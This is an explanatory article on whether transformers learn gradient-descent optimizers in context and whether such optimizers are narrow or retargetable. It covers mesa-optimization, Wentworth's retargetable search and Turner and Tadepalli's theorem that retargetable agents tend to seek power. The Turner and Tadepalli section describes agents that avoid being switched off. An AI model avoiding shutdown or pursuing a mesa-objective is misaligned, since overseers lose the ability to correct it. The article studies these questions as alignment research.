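# Narrowness and retargetability of the optimizers that transformers learn in context

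## In-context regression, gradient descent and mesa-optimization

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to adapt to a new task from examples in its prompt (the text or data it receives as input) without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a large language model given the line "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" will continue with "dog", although the line contains no instruction to translate. Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that pass a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or, in the experiments below, lists of numbers) through a stack of layers. In each layer, information can pass from one token to another.

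It is less clear how the network uses the examples. It may only recognise a task that appeared many times in training and retrieve the matching behaviour, or training may have produced a learning algorithm inside the network that runs afresh on each prompt. The second possibility particularly interests AI safety researchers, who have long worried about trained systems that do their own optimizing, possibly towards goals that nobody chose. How far this worry applies to a learned optimizer depends on how general the optimizer is, and the best-studied cases come from a very simple problem, fitting linear functions.

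### The regression experiment

Nobody can list the tasks that a large language model met in training, so it is hard to show that any given task is new to it. Researchers get around this by training small transformers from scratch on synthetic problems with known solutions. The standard set-up is that of Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*

Garg and colleagues build each prompt from a new linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where $x$ and $w$ are lists of 20 numbers and $w \cdot x$ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. They draw the coefficients $w$ and the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$ at random and compute the labels $y_i = w \cdot x_i$. The prompt contains the pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ followed by an unlabeled query input $x_q$, but not $w$. They train the network to predict $w \cdot x_q$ by minimizing the squared error. At test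 time, the weights are frozen and the functions are new.

Their network had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and was trained on 32 million functions. Its error was 0.02 with 20 examples in the prompt and 0.0006 with 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. The best possible method for this problem, least squares (explained below), has an error of exactly 0 with 20 or more examples, because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns.

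Memorization cannot explain this accuracy. Garg and colleagues calculated that a network that stored all 32 million of its training functions and picked the best match would have an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times higher than the trained network's. They also trained a version on only 10,000 distinct functions, and it did nearly as well as the original, although the best match among 10,000 would leave an error of about 0.5. The network also doesn't just copy the labels of nearby examples. When all the example inputs lay in one region of the space and the query almost always lay in another, the error with 40 examples rose only to 0.004. The weights must therefore encode some procedure for solving linear regression.

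### Loss, residual, gradient descent and attention

Fitting a function to examples requires a criterion. A loss is a rule that scores how badly a candidate function fits the examples. For a candidate with coefficients $w$ and a prompt of $n$ examples it has the general form

$$L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w \cdot x_i,\, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ compares one prediction with one label. The commonest choice of $\ell$ is squared error,

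$$\ell(\hat{y}, y) = (\hat{y} - y)^2 ,$$

and least squares is the method that picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error.

Different losses can favour different functions. Suppose three examples share the input $x = 1$ and have the labels 0, 0 and 9. Squared error is lowest at $w = 3$, the mean of the labels, while absolute error $|\hat{y} - y|$ is lowest at $w = 0$, the median. In the set-up of Garg and colleagues, the labels contain no noise, so with enough examples the true function minimizes both losses. A network's final answers in a noiseless experiment are therefore little evidence of which loss it minimizes, if it minimizes one.

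The residual is the difference between an example's label and the current prediction for it:

$$r_i = y_i - w \cdot x_i .$$

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeated small corrections. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ records, for each coefficient, how fast the loss climbs as that coefficient grows, so a step goes the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. If $L$ is half the mean squared error over the $n$ examples, the step is $w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i r_i x_i$. Each example moves $w$ along its input $x_i$, in proportion to its residual $r_i$.

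For a model with a single coefficient $w$, the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ fit $w = 2$ perfectly. If gradient descent starts from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.2, the residuals $r_i$ are 2 and 4, the products $r_i x_i$ average $(2 + 8)/2 = 5$, and the first step moves $w$ to $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. The next two steps move it to 1.5 and 1.75, each halving the remaining distance to 2. Least squares reaches 2 in one step, by the formula $(x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_2)/(x_1^2 + x_2^2) = 10/5$. Because the two procedures can end up at the same answer, a model's answers alone may not show which one it uses.

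The last piece is attention, the operation by which tokens in a transformer exchange information. An attention layer computes three vectors from every token, using matrices that training has fixed: a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, likens them to a request, an address and the content stored at that address. Token $j$ compares its request with the addresses and collects a weighted average of the contents:

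$$\text{output}_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_i (q_j \cdot k_i).$$

The softmax function turns the raw scores $q_j \cdot k_i$ into positive weights that add up to 1. (Every token has a query vector, which is different from the query input $x_q$, the unlabelled input at the end of the prompt.) Linear self-attention omits the softmax, so its output is the weighted sum $\sum_i (q_j \cdot k_i)\, v_i$. It differs from the attention used in practical transformers, but it is far easier to analyse, and many of the exact results are about it.

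This sum is closely related to a gradient step. One step from $w = 0$ gives the prediction $\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q)$ for the query input, which is a sum of labels weighted by how well each example's input aligns with the query. A linear attention layer with suitable matrices computes exactly this prediction.

### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gave the definition that most of the later debate starts from. Under this definition, an optimizer is a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (such as outputs, plans or strategies) for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A system doesn't qualify just because it produces good results. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it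 isn't an optimizer because its designer did the search.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training algorithm the base optimizer. If the model it finds is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that model a mesa-optimizer, with "mesa" coined as the opposite of "meta". Programmers specify the base objective, whereas the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the model happened to acquire in training, and the two may differ on inputs unlike those of training.

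In the regression experiment, the two levels of optimization are easy to tell apart. The base optimizer changes millions of network weights to reduce the error on the query, averaged over all the functions drawn in training. A mesa-optimizer, if the network contains one, works within a single prompt, adjusting some internal representation of the 20 coefficients to fit the examples in that prompt. From here on, "in-context optimizer" means the optimization procedure that a trained transformer carries out on the examples in its prompt.

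The definition of a mesa-optimizer depends on internal structure, so the accuracy that Garg and colleagues measured cannot settle whether their network is one. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared a transformer's predictions with those of textbook algorithms on the same prompts. On noiseless problems with 8 coefficients, a 16-layer network's predictions were close to those of least squares and much less close to those of a single gradient step. The best match changed with the depth of the network and the noise in the data, which suggests that such networks do not all learn the same algorithm. They also recovered some of these algorithms' intermediate quantities, such as the coefficient vector, from the network's activations, though they call that evidence preliminary.

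*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022) found that small transformers trained on regression prompts carry out gradient descent on squared error. In the simplest case, one layer of linear self-attention, the trained weights match weights the researchers derived by hand, up to rescaling. In the comments on a forum post summarising the paper, davidad called this "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", while nostalgebraist thought the term "mesa-optimizer" vacuous for a system that cannot adapt to a change of objective.

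The disagreement is partly about the definition of a mesa-optimizer. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to predict the next item of synthetic sequences, with no explicit division into examples and query. They again found a process that fits a linear model by gradient steps on a sum of squared errors. They call it a mesa-optimizer to stress that it was learned in training and not built into the architecture. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) use a stricter definition that requires a search and a represented objective, so someone can accept every measurement in the follow-up and still doubt that the process meets it.

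The evidence also has limits. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear model learns to perform one gradient step on a least-squares problem, but only under a certain condition on the training data. Without that condition, the trained model generally does something other than plain gradient descent. The 2022 experiments involved small networks and simple regression problems, as von Oswald and colleagues point out. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that in-context learning on classification prompts resembles both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up similar examples. A sceptical reader asked, in *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, how a language model could work out the loss from a prompt in ordinary English. This difficulty doesn't arise in the regression experiment,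 because every training prompt calls for the same kind of answer.

### One optimizer, several parts

The sceptic can also ask whether the procedure inside the small networks could be pointed at another goal or works for only one family of problems. Writers who fear learned optimizers usually have in mind general-purpose search, which takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan or solution that scores well on it. An optimizer is retargetable if changing the goal it is given, or a small part of the optimizer itself, can make it pursue a different goal. A narrow optimizer works only for the loss, inputs or functions it was trained on.

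The regression network responds to new goals in a weak sense, because it fits a different $w$ when the examples change, but it is still doing the same job on new data. Finding out whether anything more can change requires checking whether the prompt or the trained weights determine each part of the in-context optimizer. These parts include the gradient step as attention computes it, the loss whose gradient the step follows, the preconditioner (a matrix that rescales the step to correct for the spread and correlation of the inputs), and the function class (the set of functions among which the optimizer can find a fit).

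There is some evidence that how well a learned optimizer generalizes may depend on which part of the regression problem changes. Garg and colleagues multiplied either the hidden coefficients or the example inputs by a constant, without retraining the network. With 40 examples in the prompt, tripling the coefficients raised the error from 0.0006 to about 0.03. Tripling the inputs raised it to 0.58, and shrinking them to a third raised it to 0.30. Least squares would have had zero error in every case.

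## Retargetable search and why it is thought dangerous

John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), informally described general-purpose search in *What’s General-Purpose Search* (2022). Much of the later argument responds to that post or to one he wrote shortly before it.

### What goes in and what comes out

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as any procedure that takes a goal and returns a plan, whatever method it uses. The definition leaves out much of what a capable agent has to do, such as gathering information, building a model of the world and carrying out the plan. The search also doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which no efficient procedure could do.

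Humans are his main example. He describes a man whose job, over a couple of years, included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. The man did most of these things only once and still did them decently.

Any process that fits this definition is retargetable, because the goal is one of its inputs. A cleaner example is A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network of places. A* keeps a list of the places it has reached and gives each place $n$ the score

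$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance travelled so far and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go. It then explores onward from the place with the lowest score. Suppose one road from the start leads to town P, 50 km away, and another leads to town Q, 40 km away. If P is 100 km from the destination in a straight line and Q is 150 km from it, the scores are 150 and 190, so A* explores from P first. To send A* somewhere else, the user types in another destination. The straight-line distances change, but the algorithm does not.

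The estimate $h$ is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that steers the search towards promising options. Heuristics are usually specialised, and straight-line distance is no help in moderating a debate. This seems to be a problem for the idea of a general search, which would need new heuristics for every new goal. Wentworth's answer is that there are general ways to generate heuristics, and the best understood is problem relaxation. The searcher ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line, and the length of that line can serve as $h$. Ignoring walls adds possible routes and never removes any, so the best relaxed route can't be longer than the best real one:

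$$h(n) \le h^*(n),$$

where $h^*(n)$ is the true remaining distance. This is the standard condition under which A* is guaranteed to return a shortest route.

Wentworth also thinks that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. An environment imposes the same few constraints (time, money, the laws of physics) on everyone who acts in it, whatever their goals. Someone with very little free time, for example, does well to pick a time slot first, whether they are planning a grocery run, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. *Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the similar example that nearly any plan for a long journey involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, regardless of the destination.

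### Why training might produce it

Wentworth's case that trained networks will contain general-purpose search has three main premises.

The first is that training favours compact solutions. If a solution needs only a few of a network's weights, the rest can vary without changing the behaviour, so many settings of the weights implement that solution and training is more likely to find one of them. Hubinger and colleagues had already argued that a search procedure is a compressed version of the behaviour it produces. For example, a short chess program that looks ahead could in principle replace a long book of memorised openings.

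The second premise is that training on varied tasks favors generality. A system trained on many kinds of problems has to do well on all of them, and if it must also be compact, a few general components work better than many specialized ones. According to Wentworth, this requires an architecture that can express the general components and a training environment that varies enough.

The third premise is that search is recursive. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finder can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, and each of these is a search problem with its own destination. A procedure can solve all of these problems if it takes the destination as an input, but not if Seattle is built into it. This is a reason to expect retargetability even in a system that only ever has one final goal.

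Someone could accept all of Wentworth's premises and still expect the regression networks described earlier to have a fixed loss. Garg and colleagues' training rewarded generality across functions, but it didn't reward a network for accepting a criterion other than squared error. Self-calling search doesn't give a reason to expect a changeable loss either. Repeated gradient steps on a regression problem all lower the same loss, so the network has no subproblems with goals of their own.

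### Resetting the target

If a system's search takes its goal as an input, people might be able to overwrite that input. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that the AI system has an internal concept for something people would want it to aim at, such as what its user intends, and that it has developed a retargetable internal search. The first assumption follows from a version of the "natural abstraction hypothesis", roughly the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. Developers would then use interpretability tools, methods for working out what a network computes internally, to find the concept and the search process, and rewire the search's input to point at the concept.

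If the method worked, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system acquires a different goal from the one its training rewarded. It wouldn't help with outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that is good to pursue. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to repeat the retargeting regularly during training, so that a misaligned system doesn't form before they intervene.

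He acknowledges that either assumption could fail. But he suggests that if there is no retargetable search, the system might not be very dangerous. That is only true if dangerous intelligence requires such a search, and he leaves open whether it does.

### The cost of search

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, said that retargetable search was probably absent from the systems we should care about. He considers the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with weak arguments in its favour. He also thinks that search is less efficient than heuristics. A model that can do $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the narrowing happens when those plans are proposed, and changing the target of the final comparison may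 have little effect.

Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be describing brute-force search, while algorithms like A* rarely examine complete solutions. Shah said that he had such algorithms in mind too, and that A* faces the same difficulty because changing its goal also requires changing its heuristic. Wentworth then pointed to relaxation, which generates heuristics automatically, and to heuristics that many goals share.

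Ivan Vendrov disputed the compactness premise in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). The usual measure of a program's complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the same output, which ignores running time. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is perhaps the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average for a list of ten items ($10! = 3{,}628{,}800$). Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation with a fixed budget, which Vendrov illustrates as 50 steps in sequence with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Any computation the network uses for search is unavailable for a better policy, and Vendrov doesn't think gradient descent's bias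 toward short descriptions is strong enough to outweigh that disadvantage. He suggests the result might well be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

He allows that training could find search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where no other method may need less computation. He also notes that evolution selected for short descriptions because its designs had to fit through a small genome, and that future training methods might do the same. His argument covers only search in the sense of evaluating many candidates and returning the best, not control, where a system acts on the difference between the current state and a desired one, as a thermostat does.

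This last point led to a dispute in the comments about the word "search", which bears directly on transformers that learn gradient descent. Wentworth counted gradient descent as search because it accepts a very broad class of objectives and returns a point that scores well. Vendrov agreed that gradient descent is a central example as ordinarily used, when it evaluates its objective a great many times. But he wouldn't call a network "very search-like" if it ran about five gradient steps and then produced an output, because most of the optimization would come from whatever set up the starting point and the error signal. He put Gauss–Jordan elimination at the other extreme. This textbook method for solving linear equations computes the answer without considering any candidates.

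By Vendrov's standard, a small transformer that takes a few gradient steps on a regression prompt is barely searching, and one that solved the least-squares equations directly wouldn't be searching at all. Wentworth's standard depends on whether the process accepts a broad class of objectives, not on how many steps it takes. His standard is more useful for judging retargetability, because a process can take a thousand steps towards a goal that nobody can change.

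*Searching for Search* argues that the transformer architecture is a further obstacle to search. A transformer runs its layers once, in order, for each token it produces, which limits how many sequential steps it can take. Standard transformers also don't share weights between layers, so training has to learn a subroutine separately in every layer that uses it. A search that calls itself many times would therefore lose much of the compactness that was supposed to make it attractive. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, partly escape these constraints because they run the same layers again for each token of the working. The objection still applies to the small regression networks, which produce each answer in a single pass.

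### Heuristics built for one goal

Another commenter on the retargeting proposal argued that the best optimizer for a given goal and a given amount of computation will hardly ever be retargetable. The commenter's example was Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Its search through sequences of moves is retargetable, but its speed comes from specialised heuristics for judging which moves are likely to win. Those heuristics would no longer help if the goal were changed to maximising the number of pawns it ever has. Its endgame tables, which store the results of perfect play in positions with few pieces, would also be useless and would probably need recomputing. The commenter expected such heuristics to multiply a system's speed, leaving general algorithms unable to compete. Finding equally good heuristics for the new goal might take a separate learning process.

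Wentworth largely accepted this for most tasks, but replied that the specialised systems won't be the generally intelligent ones, which pose most of the existential risk. Another participant added that a system pointed at human values might pursue them inefficiently and still do well enough, as long as competition from unmodified systems wasn't fierce. The original commenter thought that even moderate competition would matter, and compared the likely gap to the one between support vector machines (an older machine-learning method) and modern neural networks. Someone else pointed out that developers who could locate a search and read off its target would gain a lot even if they couldn't change it, since they could restart training and aim for a better target.

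Stockfish is a useful comparison for the regression networks because only part of it is retargetable, which a verdict on the whole program would hide. The comparison also suggests that redirection can succeed formally while performance collapses. A redirected Stockfish would still choose moves by counting pawns, but it would choose them badly.

Shah still had doubts about how much search a trained system does. In one possible design, the system has a search subroutine, and other parts of the system formulate subgoals for it. In another, the whole system is a single search for a single goal, and Shah saw no reason why gradient descent wouldn't fill it with heuristics specific to that goal. Wentworth said he had roughly the subroutine design in mind. Shah then asked what would choose the subroutine's targets. He also asked why gradient descent hadn't already fixed the goal to be reward, if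 replacing the chooser with a fixed goal does no harm. Wentworth answered that people would reset the target of only the outermost call, and the search would still set its own targets for subproblems in service of that goal.

Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way, but he expected real systems to be "significantly more tuned to the domains they were trained on", with search in a minor role. For the same reason, he expected that retargeting an adult human's search would be difficult, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought this would work, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He conceded that most people spend most of their time operating "out of cache".

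Nobody in these exchanges had measured what a trained network does. Wentworth's premises make retargetable search more plausible in systems that face many goals. Vendrov and Shah give good reasons to doubt that it will dominate in a system with one goal and tight resource limits, a description that fits a regression transformer fairly well.

### A formal definition

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define retargetability without referring to search or to anything else inside the system. Let $\theta$ be a parameter that influences a decision, such as a list of scores for the possible outcomes, and let $\Theta$ be the set of values it can take. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the decision-maker ends up in $A$ when the parameter is $\theta$. In the simplest version of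 the definition, the decision-maker is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is one permutation $\phi$ (a fixed way of reshuffling the entries of $\theta$) such that, for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$,

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi \cdot \theta) < f(B \mid \phi \cdot \theta).$$

In other words, whenever the system favours $A$, the same reshuffle makes it favour $B$.

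Suppose an agent chooses whichever of three outcomes has the highest score. Let $A$ contain only outcome 1, and let $B$ contain outcomes 2 and 3. With the scores (9, 4, 1), the agent chooses outcome 1. Swapping the first two scores gives (4, 9, 1), and the agent chooses outcome 2. The same swap works for any list in which outcome 1 scores highest, so the agent is retargetable from $A$ to $B$. An agent that chose outcome 1 regardless of the scores would not be retargetable.

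Swapping the first and third scores would instead redirect the agent to outcome 3. Of the six ways to arrange three different scores, two make the agent choose outcome 1 and four make it choose outcome 2 or 3. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this count. Roughly, if $n$ different reshuffles redirect a system from $A$ to $B$ and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least $n$ times as many reshuffled parameters favour $B$ as favour $A$.

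If outcome 1 is being switched off, and outcomes 2 and 3 require the agent to keep running, then most ways of arranging the scores lead the agent to avoid being switched off, even though none of them rewards survival for its own sake. This is what the paper's title means by retargetable decision-makers that "tend to seek power". However, the theorem counts all reshuffled goals equally, and it does not show which goals developers will choose or training will instil.

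### When a retargetable optimizer is dangerous

The fear is that a system will keep its abilities but apply them to the wrong goal. This requires the abilities and the goal to be somewhat separable, as they are in a retargetable system. If a system's goal is spread through all of its heuristics, then in an unfamiliar situation it is more likely to become incompetent than to pursue something else competently. But a system with a fixed goal can still be dangerous if that goal is bad, and Vendrov notes that sufficiently capable control processes could be lethal too.

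The danger also depends on the range of problems the search can handle. A route planner is retargetable because it accepts any destination, but a wrong destination can only produce a wrong route. A search that can plan over anything people do, including how they run and supervise the system itself, can find far more harmful plans.

The goal also has to be about effects in the world. Commenters debated this under the forum post about the paper by von Oswald and colleagues, after davidad called the paper evidence for mesa-optimizers. One commenter granted that the networks run an internal optimization process but said it wasn't the kind that matters. The commenter argued that power-seeking depends on the structure of the function being optimized, and that much of the discussion about dangerous optimizers doesn't apply if that function doesn't grade outputs by their real-world consequences.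 Someone pointed out in reply that Hubinger and colleagues' definition contains no such requirement. If it did, the ordinary training of neural networks by gradient descent wouldn't count as optimization, which would be absurd. The same person agreed that these transformers aren't power-seeking agents, and that the paper offers no direct evidence of such agents, except to people who had thought neural networks couldn't run any optimizer.

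The reply and the original comment can both be right, because the reply is about what to call an optimizer and the comment is about which optimizers are dangerous. Events in the outside world affect the regression loss only through the numbers in the prompt. So even if the network could replace squared error with another measure of fit, it would be a more flexible curve-fitter but no closer to having goals. Its retargetability is interesting mainly as evidence about what training tends to produce.

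### Changing the examples and changing the criterion

Turner and Tadepalli's definition leaves open what $\theta$ is, and this choice can decide whether a system counts as retargetable. Consider a prompt with two examples, $(1, a)$ and $(-1, b)$, and the query input 1. Least squares gives the coefficient

$$w = \frac{1 \cdot a + (-1) \cdot b}{1^2 + (-1)^2} = \frac{a - b}{2},$$

which is also the prediction for the query. Swapping the two labels reverses its sign. If $\theta$ is the pair of labels, $A$ is "predict a positive number" and $B$ is "predict a negative number", then least squares satisfies the definition exactly. Yet nobody worried about retargetable search would be impressed, because the method is still doing the only job it can do.

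The loss depends on the examples, which are the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and on the criterion $\ell$, which compares a prediction with a label. An in-context optimizer can therefore be redirected by changing either one while the other stays the same. In the earlier example with the labels 0, 0 and 9, changing the examples by replacing the 9 with a 12 moves the squared-error answer from 3 to 4. Keeping the 9 but changing the criterion to absolute error moves the answer to 0, and changing it to the largest single error moves the answer to 4.5.

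Any learner that responds to its prompt allows the first kind of redirection. Wentworth's definition requires something closer to the second, because a general-purpose search has to accept different goals as well as different data. The second kind is also what nostalgebraist had in mind when objecting that the regression transformers have their loss hard-coded.

A new criterion could come from the prompt or from someone editing the network. The forum post asks whether a transformer would count as retargetable if a prompt, or a single internal parameter, could switch it between absolute error, squared error and largest error. It also asks how much of the circuit a person could change before it became a new circuit instead of a retargeted one, and suggests that there might be no clear cutoff.

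In a later forum discussion, a participant observed that any chatbot can already be "retargeted" with a different prompt. But a network trained on three losses might do this by storing a separate routine for each and using the prompt to choose among them, which would be algorithm selection. On those losses, its answers could be identical to those of a network with one general routine that takes the loss as an input. To tell the two networks apart, an experimenter would have to prompt them for a fourth loss that neither was trained on.

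## How an attention layer computes a gradient step

Knowing exactly what a small transformer's layers compute helps in judging whether it contains a general fitting routine or a narrow one. The clearest case is the single linear attention layer whose trained weights von Oswald and colleagues matched to weights they had derived by hand.

### Changing the labels instead of the coefficients

A transformer has no obvious place to store the coefficients $w$ that gradient descent adjusts, because its tokens carry the examples and each layer can only add a vector to each token. The derivation therefore keeps $w$ at its initial value and changes the labels instead.

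Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. (Half the mean, which the earlier example used, gives the same steps with a learning rate $n$ times as large.) One gradient step changes the coefficients by

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_i r_i x_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the residual of example $i$.

After the step, the residual of example $j$ is

$$y_j - (w + \Delta w) \cdot x_j = (y_j - \Delta w \cdot x_j) - w \cdot x_j .$$

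The right-hand side is the residual the example would have had if the coefficients had stayed at $w$ and its label had dropped by $\Delta w \cdot x_j$. Either change leaves the same residuals, and the next gradient step depends only on the residuals and the inputs. So a procedure that never touches $w$ can do all the work of gradient descent by repeating

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \eta \sum_i r_i\, (x_i \cdot x_j).$$

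This works only because the model is linear. A change of $\Delta w$ in the coefficients changes the prediction by exactly $\Delta w \cdot x_j$, whatever the coefficients were before. In most other models the effect would depend on the current coefficients, so adjusting the labels could not replace updating them.

The update is a sum over examples, weighted by the dot product of two inputs, which is the form that linear attention computes.

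### What the queries, keys and values hold

In the construction, each example token is a pair $(x_j, y_j)$ and the query token is $(x_q, 0)$. If the inputs are single numbers and descent starts from $w = 0$, the matrices are

$$W_Q = W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} \eta & 0 \\ 0 & \eta \end{pmatrix}.$$

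The query and key vectors each hold their token's input, so the score $q_j \cdot k_i$ equals $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value vector holds the label with its sign reversed. The projection matrix $P$ multiplies the weighted sum by the learning rate before the layer adds it to the token.

At $w = 0$ each label is its own residual, so this is exactly the update above. The label slot then holds the new residual, and a second layer with the same matrices can take the next step. If descent starts from other coefficients, the value matrix has to contain them, so the starting point is also part of the weights.

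The query token goes through the same update. Its label slot starts at 0 and ends at $-\Delta w \cdot x_q$, so reversing the sign gives the prediction. The construction computes keys and values from the example tokens only, so that the query token does not count as an example.

Take the earlier examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, a query input of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1. The scores between the query and the two examples are 3 and 6, and the values are $-2$ and $-4$. The layer therefore adds

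$$0.1 \times (3 \times (-2) + 6 \times (-4)) = -3$$

to the query token's label slot, and the prediction is 3. In the same pass the layer lowers the first example's label from 2 to 1 and the second's from 4 to 2.

| | Label of (1, 2) | Label of (2, 4) | Query's label slot | Prediction | Equivalent $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
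| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 2 |

The coefficient $w$ in the last column appears nowhere in the network. An observer has to infer it from the predictions.

If the labels are $-2$ and $-4$ instead, the same matrices give a first prediction of $-3$, a second of $-4.5$, and a limit of $-6$. The prompt determines which line the layers fit, the weights determine the starting point and the learning rate, and the number of layers determines the number of steps. The weights also determine the loss, which is squared error because the layer multiplies each input by the residual itself.

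A learning rate stored in the weights suits only some inputs. Suppose the function is still $y = 2x$ but the inputs are three times as large, so the examples are $(3, 6)$ and $(6, 12)$. With the same matrices, the first step takes $w$ from 0 to 9 and the second takes it to $-22.5$. Each additional layer would move $w$ further from the correct value of 2.

### Whether training finds these weights

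The hand-written matrices show only that a linear attention layer can take a gradient step. To test whether trained layers do, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on prompts with 10 examples. Each input was a list of 10 numbers drawn uniformly from between $-1$ and 1. The labels contained no noise, and every training batch used new functions. They compared the trained layer with one that used the hand-written weights, whose learning rate they tuned on 10,000 problems.

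They compared the two layers on 10,000 fresh problems, repeating the training with five random seeds. They measured the distance between the two predictions and the cosine similarity of the layers' sensitivities, meaning how the prediction changes as each entry of the query input changes. For a linear model, the sensitivities are the coefficients, and two sets of coefficients have a cosine similarity of 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. After training, the predictions nearly coincided and the cosine similarity was almost exactly 1.

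Two different algorithms could still give the same predictions, so the researchers also compared the weights. A linear layer's output depends on its weights only through two matrix products, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and projection matrices. Doubling one product while halving the other doesn't change the output. After correcting for this scaling, the trained products looked the same as the hand-written ones. A layer that averaged the trained and hand-written weights had the same loss as either.

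The most informative tests used problems unlike those in training. The researchers widened the range of the inputs, enlarged the hidden coefficients, and drew inputs from three distributions not used in training (normal, exponential and Laplace). The trained layer's loss closely followed that of gradient descent throughout, including where both did badly. Both losses rose quickly as the input range grew, for the reason given in the example above. There is no reason to expect a memorised table of answers to fail in the same way as a gradient step with a fixed learning rate.

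They also applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, although training had used it only once. With the layer's output scaled by 0.75, the loss fell steadily and matched that of repeated gradient steps. Without the scaling, both procedures soon diverged. So the layer had learned a rule that worked for more steps than it was trained on, but only after they reduced its step size by hand.

The layer's match with gradient descent depends on training it on enough different problems. When it was trained on fixed sets of problems, the smallest containing 128, it didn't align with gradient descent if the set was very small. With more than 2,048 problems, the match was almost perfect.

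Putting each input and its label in the same token also makes the task easier than it would be in ordinary text. In another experiment, a two-layer network that received inputs and labels as separate tokens matched one gradient step rather than two, and took about ten times as long to train. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token just before performance jumped, which suggests that this layer copies each label next to its input and the second layer performs the gradient step. Attempts to train the network with a linear first layer failed, so the researchers put the softmax back.

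### Deeper networks and the softmax

Stacks of linear layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Their behaviour matched GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs between steps. To match a five-layer network almost perfectly, the researchers had to tune a separate learning rate and input correction for each layer. For this network, averaging the trained and hand-written weights now raised the loss.

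Restoring the softmax also weakens the match, because its weights are always positive. In the worked example, the scores of 3 and 6 become weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the layer returns roughly 3.9, an average of the two labels. For a query input of $-3$, the linear layer correctly flips the sign of its answer and returns $-3$. The softmax layer returns about 2.1, since an average of 2 and 4 can't be negative, and rescaling the output by a constant can't correct both answers.

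Two attention heads, which run in parallel within one layer, can partly fix this. For small scores $s$, the exponential in the softmax is close to $1 + s$, so subtracting one head from another cancels the 1 and leaves a term proportional to $s$. A trained two-headed softmax layer showed this pattern in its weights. Its loss was much closer to gradient descent's than a single head's was, but did not quite match it.

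Layer normalization, which standardises the numbers inside each token and is used in nearly all practical transformers, caused a similar loss of accuracy and alignment.

### How much the match proves

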